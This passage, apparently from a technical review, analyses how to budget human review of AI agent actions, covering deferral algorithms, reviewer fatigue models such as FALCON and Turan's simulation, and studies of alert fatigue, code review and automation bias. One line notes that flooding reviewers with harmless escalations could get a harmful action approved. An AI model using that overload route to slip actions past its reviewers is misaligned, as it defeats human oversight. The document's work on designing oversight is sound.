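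Extra reviews barely reduced the average loss in these tests. Under the simple method, it was 757 when analysts could review 20% of applications and 754 when they could review 50%. The additional applications had low fraud scores, so few were fraudulent, and the analysts probably rejected some legitimate customers whom the model would have accepted. The simple method still used all of the analysts' capacity. A rule with Okati and colleagues' cutoff would have stopped sending them applications once they no longer improved on the model.

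Changing the batch size made little difference either, but this doesn't show that daily and monthly limits are interchangeable. The researchers set capacity as a share of each batch, so no batch had four times the usual cases with only the usual number of analysts.

An operations team with few records could start by escalating the cases with the lowest agent confidence, up to a cap. Estimates of engineers' errors are worth adding once they predict mistakes on cases the team didn't use to build them.

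### Deciding as cases arrive

DeCCaF needs the whole batch before it can assign anything, but incidents arrive one at a time. Suppose the five cases from the start of this section arrive in the order A, D, C, E, B. An engineer who accepts every case where they improve on the agent uses both reviews on A and D, which leaves 1.38 expected errors, barely better than no reviews. A policy that escalates only when review would reduce expected errors by more than 0.15 would pass over A and D, escalate C and B, and leave 0.90 expected errors. With the right threshold, a policy can judge each case without seeing the others, but nobody knows the right threshold at the start of the shift.

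Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, study how to assign cases to agents, which can be people or models, when each agent has a target share of the cases. They prove that the best policy subtracts a penalty from each agent's expected accuracy on a case and picks the agent with the highest result. Their method adjusts these penalties as it assigns cases.

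The method sets prices using a running count, called a virtual queue, for each agent. The count goes up by one when the agent gets a case and goes down by the agent's target share whenever any case arrives, but never below zero. The price is the count multiplied by a constant, which the researchers set at 0.5.

Suppose an engineer has a target of 10% of cases and an operations agent has no limit. After one escalation, the engineer is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 cases over target, and the threshold for escalating the next case is an accuracy gain of 0.45. If that case is a database fault on which the engineer is 35 percentage points more accurate than the agent, the agent keeps it, because 0.35 is less than 0.45. Each case the agent handles lowers the threshold by 0.05. If the same fault arrives after five such cases, the threshold is 0.20 and the engineer gets it.

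In a simulation with two agents, the researchers calculated that the correct difference between the two prices was 0.481, and the virtual queues produced an average difference of 0.471. The researchers also prove that, with two agents and this constant, the number of cases each agent receives stays within eight of its target over a run of any length. The proof doesn't extend to set-ups in which one agent has no limit.

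The count in a virtual queue falls when a new case arrives, not as time passes, and it doesn't measure how many cases are waiting. If 400 incidents arrive in an hour, the count falls 400 times and the engineer gets about 40 of the incidents. The method therefore controls the average share of cases escalated, and would need a separate cap to limit how many an engineer gets in a shift.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets. It lowered the error rate by 0.6 to 10.7 percentage points compared with random assignment at the same target shares. In one test, which paired an image model with a real person's classifications of noisy images, the improvement was 1.3 to 4.2 points, although the 2,000 tasks were 200 images repeated ten times. Random assignment ignores everything about a case, so these results can't show whether the method would beat a confidence threshold.

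Making assignments in batches of 100 lowered errors a little further on the one dataset used to test batching. Very small batches made it harder to keep to the target shares, and very large ones delayed learning. Batching is too slow for incidents, because at the rate in the AWS trial described earlier, about 14 incidents a week, a batch of 100 would take seven weeks to fill.

Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024), in *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, study a total budget for human review for a model that is already trained, where tasks arrive one at a time and may change in kind. According to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, they treat the choice between the model and the human as a contextual bandit problem, in which an algorithm uses the results of earlier choices to improve later ones. Each human review uses part of the budget, so the algorithm has to weigh the benefit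 of reviewing this case against what the same review might achieve later.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* criticises their assumption that a generalized linear model can describe how accuracy depends on the case. In such a model, each feature of a case raises or lowers the chance of success by a fixed amount on some scale. The model can't represent an engineer who is excellent at database faults except just after a release, unless someone adds that combination as a feature.

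Wu and colleagues point out another assumption, that the algorithm receives feedback afterwards on how both the model and the human would have done on every case. Their own method uses only the result from whichever one decided the case. An operations team has an amount of feedback between these two, because it can check both the agent's proposal and the human's review on escalated cases but only the agent's action on the others.

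The people available also change from shift to shift. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Montreuil, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this situation and limits how much worse it can do than the best rule. Over T cases, the total shortfall grows no faster than T^(2/3), so halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes eight times as many cases. Under more favourable conditions it takes four times as many, but a team with 14 incidents a week would need a long time to see either number of cases.

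### From minutes to a number of reviews

A team can work out a cap on escalations from the time its engineers have to read proposals and investigate the faults that remain after a denial. Suppose an engineer can give two hours of an eight-hour shift to this work, and reading a proposal takes ten minutes. If the engineer denies one proposal in five and each investigation takes 40 minutes, the average escalation takes 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 18 minutes, so the cap is six per shift. Counting only reading time would give a cap of 12.

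With a cap of six, reviews fit into two hours on average, but many shifts run over. Two denials push the total to 140 minutes, and if denials are independent, two or more occur in about 34% of full shifts. With a cap of four, the engineer runs over only after three denials, which happens in about 3% of full shifts. The team has to decide whether two extra reviews on most days justify running over in about a third of full shifts.

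The cap also depends on the escalation policy. As the policy gets better at finding the agent's mistakes, a larger share of the proposals it escalates deserve denial. If the share of denials rises from 20% to 40%, the average escalation takes 26 minutes and only four fit into two hours. A team should therefore measure review times again after changing the policy.

These calculations show how many reviews fit into a shift. An engineer might start approving proposals carelessly well before the time runs out, and a team can't find that separate limit from a timesheet.

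### Dangerous cases and late arrivals

Any cap on escalations can leave a dangerous case with the agent. Suppose that in case E the agent proposes deleting a live database. The agent is 95% likely to be right and the engineer would do only slightly better, so ranking cases by errors prevented puts E last.

Weighting each error by its damage changes the order. With the earlier figures of 1,000 reviews for a wrong deletion and 20 for other mistakes, reviewing E prevents damage worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 reviews, compared with six for B and five for C. E now comes first, but that ranking depends on a difference of one percentage point between the agent's and the engineer's error rates, and a team would need records of several thousand deletions to measure it.

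Mandatory review for irreversible actions doesn't require that estimate. If E takes one of the two budgeted reviews, B gets the other and the agent keeps C. Expected errors rise from 0.90 to 1.14, about the same as under the confidence ranking. Expected damage still falls, from 67 reviews' worth to 62, if the engineer really is one point better. If the team instead adds the review of E to the budget, expected errors fall to 0.89, but the engineer must then review three cases in the time available for two.

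On some shifts the mandatory cases alone will exceed the cap, so the team needs to decide in advance how to handle them. It could page a second engineer, or have the agent take a reversible step, such as a restart, and leave the deletion until someone is free, though customers may then have a half-working service. Letting the agent delete without review would defeat the purpose of the rule. The mandatory category also has to stay narrow, because every action type a manager adds takes reviews away from cases where the engineer might help more.

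A dangerous fault can also arrive late in a shift, when the engineer has already used all the reviews. The team can hold some back, but those reviews go unused if nothing serious happens. Suppose one review is left halfway through, and on 30% of shifts the second half brings a fault where a review would prevent damage worth seven reviews. After subtracting the review itself, saving it is worth 0.30 × (7 − 1) = 1.8 on average. Using it now also takes one review, so the engineer should do so only on a case worth more than 2.8. A case worth 2.5 stays with the agent, and on the 70% of shifts when no serious fault follows, the team loses the net benefit of 1.5 it would have gained by reviewing that case.

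The reserve should shrink as the shift goes on. With an hour left, the chance of a serious fault might be 5%. That lowers the bar from 2.8 to 1.3, so the engineer can take the case worth 2.5.

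## Policies for reviewers who tire

The budget rules in the previous section assume that an engineer's fortieth review of a shift is as accurate as the first. If engineers tire, each escalation makes their later reviews a little less accurate. A *reliability curve* describes this effect by giving the probability of a correct review after a given number of earlier reviews.

In one simple model of fatigue, a reviewer catches every fault in her first 25 cases, and each further case lowers her chance of catching a fault by two percentage points. By her 35th case, that chance is 80%. If 20 more cases will follow and each has a 10% chance of being faulty, reviewing the 35th lowers the expected number of later catches by 20 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.04. The review is worthwhile only if the case has more than a 5% chance of being faulty, since 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. If only two more cases will follow, the threshold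 falls to 0.5%.

This cost is separate from the price of a review, because a team with enough hours to review everything would still pay it.

Besides tiredness, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists disengagement and too much trust in automated output as reasons reviews get worse, and warns that scrutiny can fade long before any failure gets through. A single curve can cover all three causes if they grow with the number of reviews.

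### How FALCON models a working session

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, build a deferral rule around a reliability curve. Their system, FALCON, assumes that people warm up before they tire. If n is the number of cases the human has answered in the session, their accuracy w(n) is:

- during the warm-up, up to case n₁: w(n) = start + (peak − start) × (n/n₁)²
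- after that: w(n) = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k × (n − n₂)))

The start, peak and floor are levels of accuracy. The number n₂ marks the middle of the decline, and k controls how steep it is. In one of the paper's example settings, applied to a session of 100 cases, the human's accuracy starts at 90%, rises close to 100% after five cases, then falls to 85% after about 38 cases and 73% after 60.

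The count n rises by one when the human answers a case and stays the same when the AI does. It never falls during a session, so breaks don't help, and it resets to zero for the next session to represent a night's rest. Mou and colleagues used the same curve shape in one of their tests, but their simulated human tires at the same rate however many cases the system sends. In FALCON, a human who gets fewer cases takes longer to tire.

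FALCON uses the current image and the count n to choose who answers. It learns through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying choices and observing the results. In simulated sessions of 100 or 200 images, it receives one point for each correct final answer, and training gradually makes the choices that led to higher totals more likely. Standard learning to defer can use a fixed set of past decisions, but those records don't show how well a person would have answered the 80th image if the system had answered the previous 20 itself.

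The operator also sets a lower and an upper limit on the share of cases the human answers. For a coverage of about 40%, Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 55% and 65%. During training, one penalty grows while the human's share is above the upper limit, which discourages deferral much as a penalty on each review would. Another grows while the share is below the lower limit and encourages deferral.

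Both limits apply to the average over many sessions, so they don't cap the number of cases in a particular shift. The lower limit can also force the system to send cases to a tired human when the AI would do better. Okati and colleagues' budget rule has no lower limit.

At any workload, FALCON's simulated human is equally accurate on every image. The best policy therefore needs only the AI's chance of being right on the image and a threshold that depends on the human's workload and the number of cases left. In principle, an operations team could get the same behaviour from a confidence threshold that falls as the engineer tires. A real engineer is better at some faults than others, so a full policy would also need to account for the type of fault.

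### FALCON against four other methods

Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, using simulated humans in every test. Cifar100 contains photographs of objects in 100 categories, Chaoyang has samples of colon tissue in four categories, MiceBone has microscope images of collagen fibres in three, and Flickr10K has photographs labelled with one of eight emotions. On Cifar100, the simulated humans started at 70% to 90% accuracy, peaked at 80% to 100%, and could fall to between 40% and 50%. The AI alone was right 65% of the time, so it was usually less accurate than a fresh human and more accurate than an exhausted one.

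The baselines were four learning-to-defer methods that don't account for workload. The one-stage method comes from Mozannar and Sontag, and the two-stage method from *Predict Responsibly*. L2D-Pop adapts to a new person from a few examples of their answers, and EA-L2D estimates each person's accuracy on each category. The table shows the percentage area under the accuracy–coverage curve, which is the combined accuracy averaged over all coverage levels.

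| Dataset | One-stage | Two-stage | L2D-Pop | EA-L2D | FALCON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar100 | 70.87 | 70.50 | 71.01 | 66.26 | 74.01 |
| Chaoyang | 83.24 | 83.15 | 82.65 | 82.39 | 84.13 |
| Flickr10K | 63.06 | 61.77 | 62.72 | 63.26 | 64.40 |
| MiceBone | 84.61 | 84.58 | 83.96 | 84.59 | 86.08 |

FALCON beat the best baseline by 3.0 points on Cifar100 and by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other datasets. Coverage was equal in the comparison, so FALCON didn't win by using the human more, but none of the baselines was a plain confidence threshold.

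When the researchers trained and tested every method on three separate patterns of fatigue using Cifar100, FALCON's lead over the best baseline grew as the human tired faster. It led by 0.8 points when the human stayed above 80% accuracy, by 3.8 under ordinary fatigue, and by 5.0 when accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 cases. When the methods had trained only on a broad mix of patterns, the leads were about 2.5, 4.6 and 4.2 points. Dividing the work between human and AI had no clear advantage when the human barely tired, but it beat leaving everything to either one under the other two patterns.

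Unlike the baselines, FALCON accounts for workload and has a memory component that carries information through the session. Zhang and colleagues added this component, but not the reinforcement learning, to the one-stage method. That method's accuracy improved at high coverage and fell at low coverage. FALCON stayed ahead throughout, so memory alone doesn't explain its advantage.

The way the baselines were trained may explain part of FALCON's advantage. These methods need a human answer for every training case, so the researchers generated a full sequence of answers from a tiring person for each session. A baseline could therefore learn to defer as if the human had answered every case, even when it would send them only a tenth of the cases. Zhang and colleagues say that FALCON's advantage on Chaoyang and MiceBone was especially large at high coverage, where the human has little chance to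 tire. With settings in the middle of the paper's ranges, someone who has answered ten of 100 cases is still about 92% accurate, compared with a peak of 95%, so avoiding fatigue can't improve accuracy much there. An operations team would probably work at high coverage too.

In a study of radiologists reading mammograms, recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. Another test applied this measured decline to the Chaoyang images, and FALCON again did best, although a simulated human still gave the answers.

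Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people's fatigue varies and that the model treats every case as equally tiring. A glance at a restart and an hour spent on a network fault would each add one to the count. The model also simplifies by resetting the count overnight. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that many reviewers of AI-written code approved more of it over time with less scrutiny, and a night's sleep may not reverse that habit.

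### Turan's simulation of 125 agent actions

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applies the idea to an AI coding agent that asks permission before it acts. This is closer to operations, because the human approves or rejects a proposed action instead of answering from scratch. Turan wrote 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The last two groups, 83 actions in total, count as dangerous.

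A guard program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the others go to the reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of cases reviewed so far, counting the current one, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C at 25, this is the curve used at the start of the section, with the addition that reliability never falls below 20%. Turan then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate at which the fewest dangerous actions got through. An action can get through because the guard allowed it or because the tired reviewer approved it.

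| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Missed at the best rate | Missed when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating everything was worse than escalating about two thirds. Anyone who can trigger many harmless escalations could overload reviewers to get a harmful action approved.

But the best rates are far above the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the best rate of 64% means 80 reviews. Turan didn't test a cap at 25, but it would do worse than escalating everything. Even if all 25 reviewed actions were dangerous and the reviewer caught every one, the other 58 of the 83 actions labelled dangerous (70%) would go ahead. A cap at 10 would miss at least 88%, and a cap at 50 would miss at least 40%. So in this simulation, it helps to escalate less than everything, but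 not to limit escalations to the number a reviewer can handle at full accuracy.

That result depends on how common dangerous actions are. Two thirds of the actions in Turan's study are dangerous, so 25 reviews can't cover them. The best agent in the tests by Bi and colleagues was wrong in 11% of cases. An operations agent with that error rate would make about 14 errors in 125 cases, and 25 well-chosen reviews could catch them all.

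The number of dangerous actions also depends on who labels them. Turan had a language model label the set while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious one labelled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the pragmatic labels, only 38 actions would be dangerous, and a cap at 25 could miss as few as 34% of them. Many of the 52 actions labelled as needing approval might be fine once a person has looked at them, so a tired reviewer who approves one hasn't necessarily allowed harm.

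Turan acknowledges that the curve is an assumption, not a measurement of people, so the finding that more oversight can reduce safety follows from the model. Turan also notes that all the results use one small set of actions and one person's labels. The curve starts at perfect accuracy, but real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so Turan expects real miss rates to be higher. *Headroom*, the project's web page, likewise describes the results as modelling and not a human study. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to FALCON and presents the contribution as a way to measure the effects of reviewer fatigue for coding agents.

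### When a cap beats reviewing everything

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the usual argument for escalating less, which is that reviewers with a fixed amount of attention can give less to each case if they review every one. It doesn't measure review depth or the defects that got through, and calls the benefit "a design claim rather than a demonstrated result". Turan's curve is simple enough that we can calculate when the claim would hold. The figures below apply that curve to a hypothetical shift, and Turan doesn't report them.

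An engineer with a capacity of 25 receives 65 proposals in random order. She catches every fault in the first 25. From the 26th proposal, her reliability falls by two percentage points each time, reaching the 20% floor at the 65th and averaging 59% over those 40 proposals. Across the shift, she catches (25 + 40 × 0.59) / 65, or about 75%, of the faults.

With a cap of 25, she never tires and catches every fault in the proposals she reviews, but the agent carries out the other 40 unchecked. The cap catches more faults than reviewing everything only if the chosen 25 contain more than 75% of them. A random choice would contain 38% on average. If eight of the 65 proposals are faulty, reviewing everything catches six on average, so the 25 would have to include at least seven.

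A looser cap is easier to justify. For each cap, the table shows what share of the faults must be in the reviewed cases for the cap to match a full review, if those cases also arrive in random order.

| Cases reviewed | Average reliability | Share of faults needed | Share in a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 75% | 38% |
| 40 | 94% | 80% | 62% |
| 50 | 87% | 86% | 77% |

A cap of 25 is justified only if the agent's score picks out faulty proposals almost twice as well as chance. A cap of 40 requires a score only about 1.3 times as good as chance, because the engineer loses little accuracy in the first 15 cases beyond her capacity. A team with a mediocre score should therefore set its cap some way above the point where reviews begin to get worse.

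In this model, any cap on reviews makes things worse if the score can't rank cases at all. Each extra review has at least a 20% chance of catching a fault, and leaving out cases at random drops the more dangerous ones as often as the rest. The ARGUS confidence labels would be a poor basis for a cap because they showed no sign of separating good fixes from bad.

The result would be less favourable to full review if engineers decided cases from scratch, as in FALCON. There, the human's answer replaces the AI's, so a person who is right 45% of the time may overrule an AI that is right 65% of the time. In Turan's simulation, a reviewer who approves without looking gets the same outcome as an agent that acts alone. But that simulation doesn't count sound actions that a tired reviewer rejects. If an exhausted engineer rejects good fixes, a case could end worse with her review than if the agent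 had handled it alone.

### Why the order of reviews matters

The calculation changes if the engineer can choose which case to take next. Suppose the score is just good enough for the cap of 25 to break even, so the 25 riskiest cases contain 75% of the faults and the other 40 contain the rest, spread evenly. On the same curve, the results are:

| Policy | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Review only the 25 riskiest | 75% |
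| Review all 65, riskiest first | 90% |
| Review all 65, in random order | 75% |
| Review all 65, least risky first | 57% |

If the engineer reviews the riskiest cases first, she checks the top 25 while she is fresh and still catches 59% of the faults in the other 40. Adding those 40 low-risk cases at the end does no harm in this model, because no riskier case comes after them. If she reviews them first, she reaches the riskiest 25 after 40 reviews and catches only 44% of the faults in them.

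Extra escalations can backfire in an approval system like Turan's only if the added cases are less dangerous than the ones already escalated and come before some of the dangerous ones. A score that ranks cases well makes the first condition more likely, because lowering the escalation threshold then adds mainly safe cases. The second condition depends on when cases arrive and whether anyone can reorder them.

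The order of the actions probably affected Turan's own figures. With a capacity of 25 and all 125 actions escalated in random order, the curve implies that the reviewer would miss about 52% of the dangerous ones on average. Turan reports 57%, and the figures for the other capacities are also higher than random order would give, which suggests that dangerous actions came late in the list. If all the dangerous actions had come first, the reviewer would have missed 37%, which is lower than the 42% at Turan's best escalation rate, though nobody could sort the actions perfectly in advance. With all the safe actions first, the reviewer would have missed 74%.

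An engineer can sort only the cases that are already waiting, so sorting works best in the minutes after a bad release, when 20 proposals may be in the queue at once. On a quiet evening, the queue may hold just one low-risk proposal. Holding it until the end of the shift would save the engineer's attention for a more dangerous one but leave the fault in place for hours. When cases can't wait, a cap or a higher standard early in the shift substitutes for sorting.

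Even when sorting is possible, the low-risk reviews at the end take time. In the model, a night's rest removes all their effects, but in practice an engineer who works through all 65 cases may start the next shift tired.

### Backlog and tiredness

A policy could respond to the backlog without a reliability curve. For example, it could escalate cases below 95% confidence when nothing is waiting and lower the threshold by one point for each waiting case, down to some minimum. With ten cases waiting, it would escalate only those below 85%. A team can count the waiting cases but has to estimate how tired a reviewer is.

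The number of cases waiting and the number an engineer has already reviewed can call for opposite changes to the escalation threshold. At the start of a shift, a rested engineer may find 12 cases waiting, and a backlog rule would hold back cases that she could review well. At five in the morning, after 50 reviews, the queue may be empty. The backlog rule would then return to its quiet-day threshold and send borderline cases to someone who, on Turan's curve with a capacity of 25, catches about half of the faults. A policy that aims to protect both speed and review quality needs both counts, because the backlog shows how long the next case will be delayed, and the number of reviews done is a better guide to how carefully the engineer will read it.

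A team also needs a fatigue curve that fits its own engineers. Ordinary approval records are a poor source because busy shifts often bring unfamiliar faults, so a rise in mistakes could come from harder cases as easily as from tiredness. The team could instead insert proposals with known errors at random points in the shift, make sure the agent can't carry them out, and record how many the engineer rejects. It would need about 50 of these tests early in shifts and 50 late to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the rejection rate from 95% to 75%. At one test per shift, that takes 100 shifts, and each test uses a review that could have gone to a real case.

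## What studies of human reviewers show

Most of the fatigue results in the previous section come from simulated people. The simulations assume that reviewers do worse as cases pile up, and that they judge an escalated case as they would if no AI were involved. Studies of real people can test both assumptions. Nearly all of these studies come from medicine, code review, image labelling or security, so they provide only indirect evidence about engineers facing an outage.

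### Clinicians and their reminders

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Their software showed a reminder when a patient was due for care such as a flu vaccine, and a drug alert when a prescription might clash with an allergy or another medicine. The data covered 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

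The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder a clinician got per appointment, and 10% lower for each five-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

If the first relationship were causal, adding reminders would soon reduce the total number that clinicians accept. Going from two reminders per appointment to three would multiply the number of reminders by 1.5 and the acceptance rate by 0.7, so clinicians would accept 5% more in total. Going from three to four would make them accept 7% fewer, and the median clinician already got 3.2 per appointment.

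But the study compares different clinicians rather than the same clinician on light and heavy days. A clinician with sicker patients gets more reminders and may have better reasons to decline them. The researchers adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had, but they had no data on interruptions or time pressure.

Two of the findings don't fit the idea that reviewers simply wear out. Clinicians with more patients or appointments per year accepted reminders about as often as their colleagues did. And of six new reminders, only the one for flu had acceptance that peaked early and then fell, probably because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. However, annual totals don't measure tiredness at the end of a long day, which is what a reliability curve describes.

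The results suggest that an operations team should check whether escalations are bunched together or repetitive before looking at the total number. If one fault produces six nearly identical proposals, merging them into one may help more than cutting six unrelated proposals from the week. The comparison with operations is loose, though, because a clinician can dismiss a flu reminder and carry on with the appointment, while an operations agent stops until someone answers.

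### Ignored alerts and wrong decisions

Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, but Ancker and colleagues didn't check whether they were right to dismiss the rest. Often they may have been, so the low rate may reflect the quality of the alerts more than how well clinicians reviewed them.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines two separate measures for security teams: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, and the drop in analysts' accuracy over a shift. For the second, it cites interviews with analysts about their own work, not measurements of their accuracy. In operations, an unanswered proposal leaves the payment service broken, while a careless approval can break something else.

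Ancker and colleagues review some earlier research that comes closer to measuring wrong decisions. In one study, experts reviewed patients' charts and judged which dismissals of drug-interaction alerts were inappropriate. The only factor linked to inappropriate dismissals was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. A randomised trial of public-health messages found that each additional message per week cut the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%, although remembering a message isn't the same as acting on it correctly. However, an influential review of drug alerts found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed.

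Another study in the same review found that pharmacists dismissed 93% of alerts before their hospital retired the irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The pharmacists may have become more attentive, but the rate could also have fallen without any change in their behaviour. Suppose the hospital removed 50 of every 100 alerts and pharmacists had been dismissing all 50. They would then dismiss 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. Similarly, if a team cuts its escalations and the rejection rate changes, the cause may be the new mix of cases rather than a change in how reviewers behave.

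*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Staff ignored alarms and sometimes switched them off. Some studies also reported poorer clinical decisions among staff who saw noisy readings and frequent false alarms. Poorer decisions are closer to a fall in review quality than ignored alarms are, but noisy readings could mislead even a well-rested nurse, so the number of alarms may not be the cause.

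### Code review at twice the volume

Code review is more like approving an agent's fix than a medical reminder is, because the reviewer reads a finished proposal and accepts or rejects it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague usually reviews before merging it into the product.

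Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing by only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
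| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra work by approving roughly twice as many without comment. The total grew by a factor of 3.1, and the number of changes that no human commented on grew about fourfold.

We would expect this result if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention, but it doesn't prove that they did. By the end, an AI tool had already reviewed most changes, so human reviewers may have had less to add. The company also began to approve some changes automatically. A reviewer can also read code carefully and approve it without comment, and the records don't show how long anyone spent reading.

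Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which they consider essentially flat. The share that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the one or two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

### Would reverts reveal poorer review?

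The merge rate can't show whether reviewers are doing their job, since a reviewer who approves everything raises it. Reverts are more informative, but they miss faults that no one notices and faults that someone patches instead of undoing the change.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty. Reviewers catch 30 of them, 20 get through, and developers later revert a quarter of those, or five. After the workload doubles, reviewers catch only 20 of the 50, so 30 get through. If developers are now too busy to look closely at old code and revert only a sixth of those 30, the revert rate stays at five per 1,000 changes, even though 50% more faults have reached customers. The revert rate could also stay flat despite weaker checking if the AI wrote better code over time, because it would propose fewer faulty changes.

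The missing reviews may also have added little. If human comments at this company were mostly about style, or if the AI reviewer catches the same bugs people did, the company could have halved the share of changes that get human comments with little harm. He and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and they acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. A new reviewer could count the faults in a random sample of changes approved without comment, which would give a much better answer than the revert rate.

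Operations teams miss some bad approvals in a similar way. If a tired engineer approves a restart for the payment service's memory fault, the restart will appear to work, so nobody will roll it back. To catch the mistake, the team would have to count faults that return in the following days.

### Mixed evidence from open source

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests made by people working with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that in the typical project, almost all merged pull requests were reviewed, whether a human or an agent wrote them. The samples differ, but both findings could be true of the same projects. The first is a share of all pull requests, so a few projects with thousands of unreviewed pull requests can dominate it, while the second describes the median project.

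Among projects that skip reviews, 69% of agent-written changes to tests went unreviewed, as did 41% of agent-written refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% of agent-written bug fixes. The paper takes this as a sign that developers choose what to review by its apparent risk, which would be an informal version of budgeted escalation.

Human review can also become less thorough while the share of changes reviewed stays the same. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. The share of pull requests without detected AI use that got a human review stayed at about 80%, but human comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of pull request. The paper suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though longer changes could also explain the drop if people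 wrote as many comments on each change as before. AI-written changes were less likely to be reviewed than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor.

### Telling people that the AI is unsure

Researchers have tested how a case is presented to a person more carefully than they have tested workload, because they can vary a message at random. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked 198 people recruited online whether there was an animal in each of 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. A model had deferred on all 80, and the researchers chose them so that the model's own guess was right for exactly half.

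Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both. With no message, people were right 58.4% of the time. The note alone raised this to 61.9%. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image, but they didn't record how long anyone took.

Showing the model's guess lowered accuracy overall, from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its guess were right 41.9% of the time, 8.7 points lower than with no message. When the model was right, seeing the guess raised their accuracy by only 5.1 points. Psychologists call the tendency to follow a machine's wrong answer *automation bias*. Participants were more likely to go along with the model when they were unsure themselves.

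The harm depends on how often the model is right. With these two figures, the gains and losses from showing the guess cancel out when it is correct in about 63% of the cases people receive (0.63 × 5.1 ≈ 0.37 × 8.7). An operations agent with a threshold of 0.95 escalates many cases in which it is 80% or 90% likely to be right, and showing the proposed fix on those could help more than it hurts. When the agent is close to guessing, the team could show the evidence first and the conclusion only after the engineer has formed a view. These suggestions are extrapolated from results on blurry wildlife photographs, and the researchers doubt that their specific results would carry over to other tasks or to experts.

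The experiment also shows why a team shouldn't use its reviewers' accuracy on all cases to estimate their accuracy on escalated ones. Volunteers who labelled the wider collection of photographs were right about 96% of the time, while participants who saw no message were right on 58.4% of the deferred images. The two groups were different people, and the researchers chose a balanced set of images, so the gap doesn't reflect difficulty alone. But the images the model got wrong were also harder for people. Participants who didn't see the model's prediction were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong.

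### Withholding part of the answer

The wildlife task had one question per image, so the model either gave its answer or withheld it. But an incident can have several causes at once, and an agent may be confident about some and unsure about others. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) studied a medical version of this problem with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

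The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments for three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have any combination of them. Each clinician decided three cases without AI and then six with it. For those six, half the clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other half, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to them. The results are for the conditions on which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld:

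| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Seeing wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 points. Withholding those predictions recovered five of those points, entirely through fewer unneeded treatments. Clinicians still missed about as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions, and significantly more than when they worked without AI.

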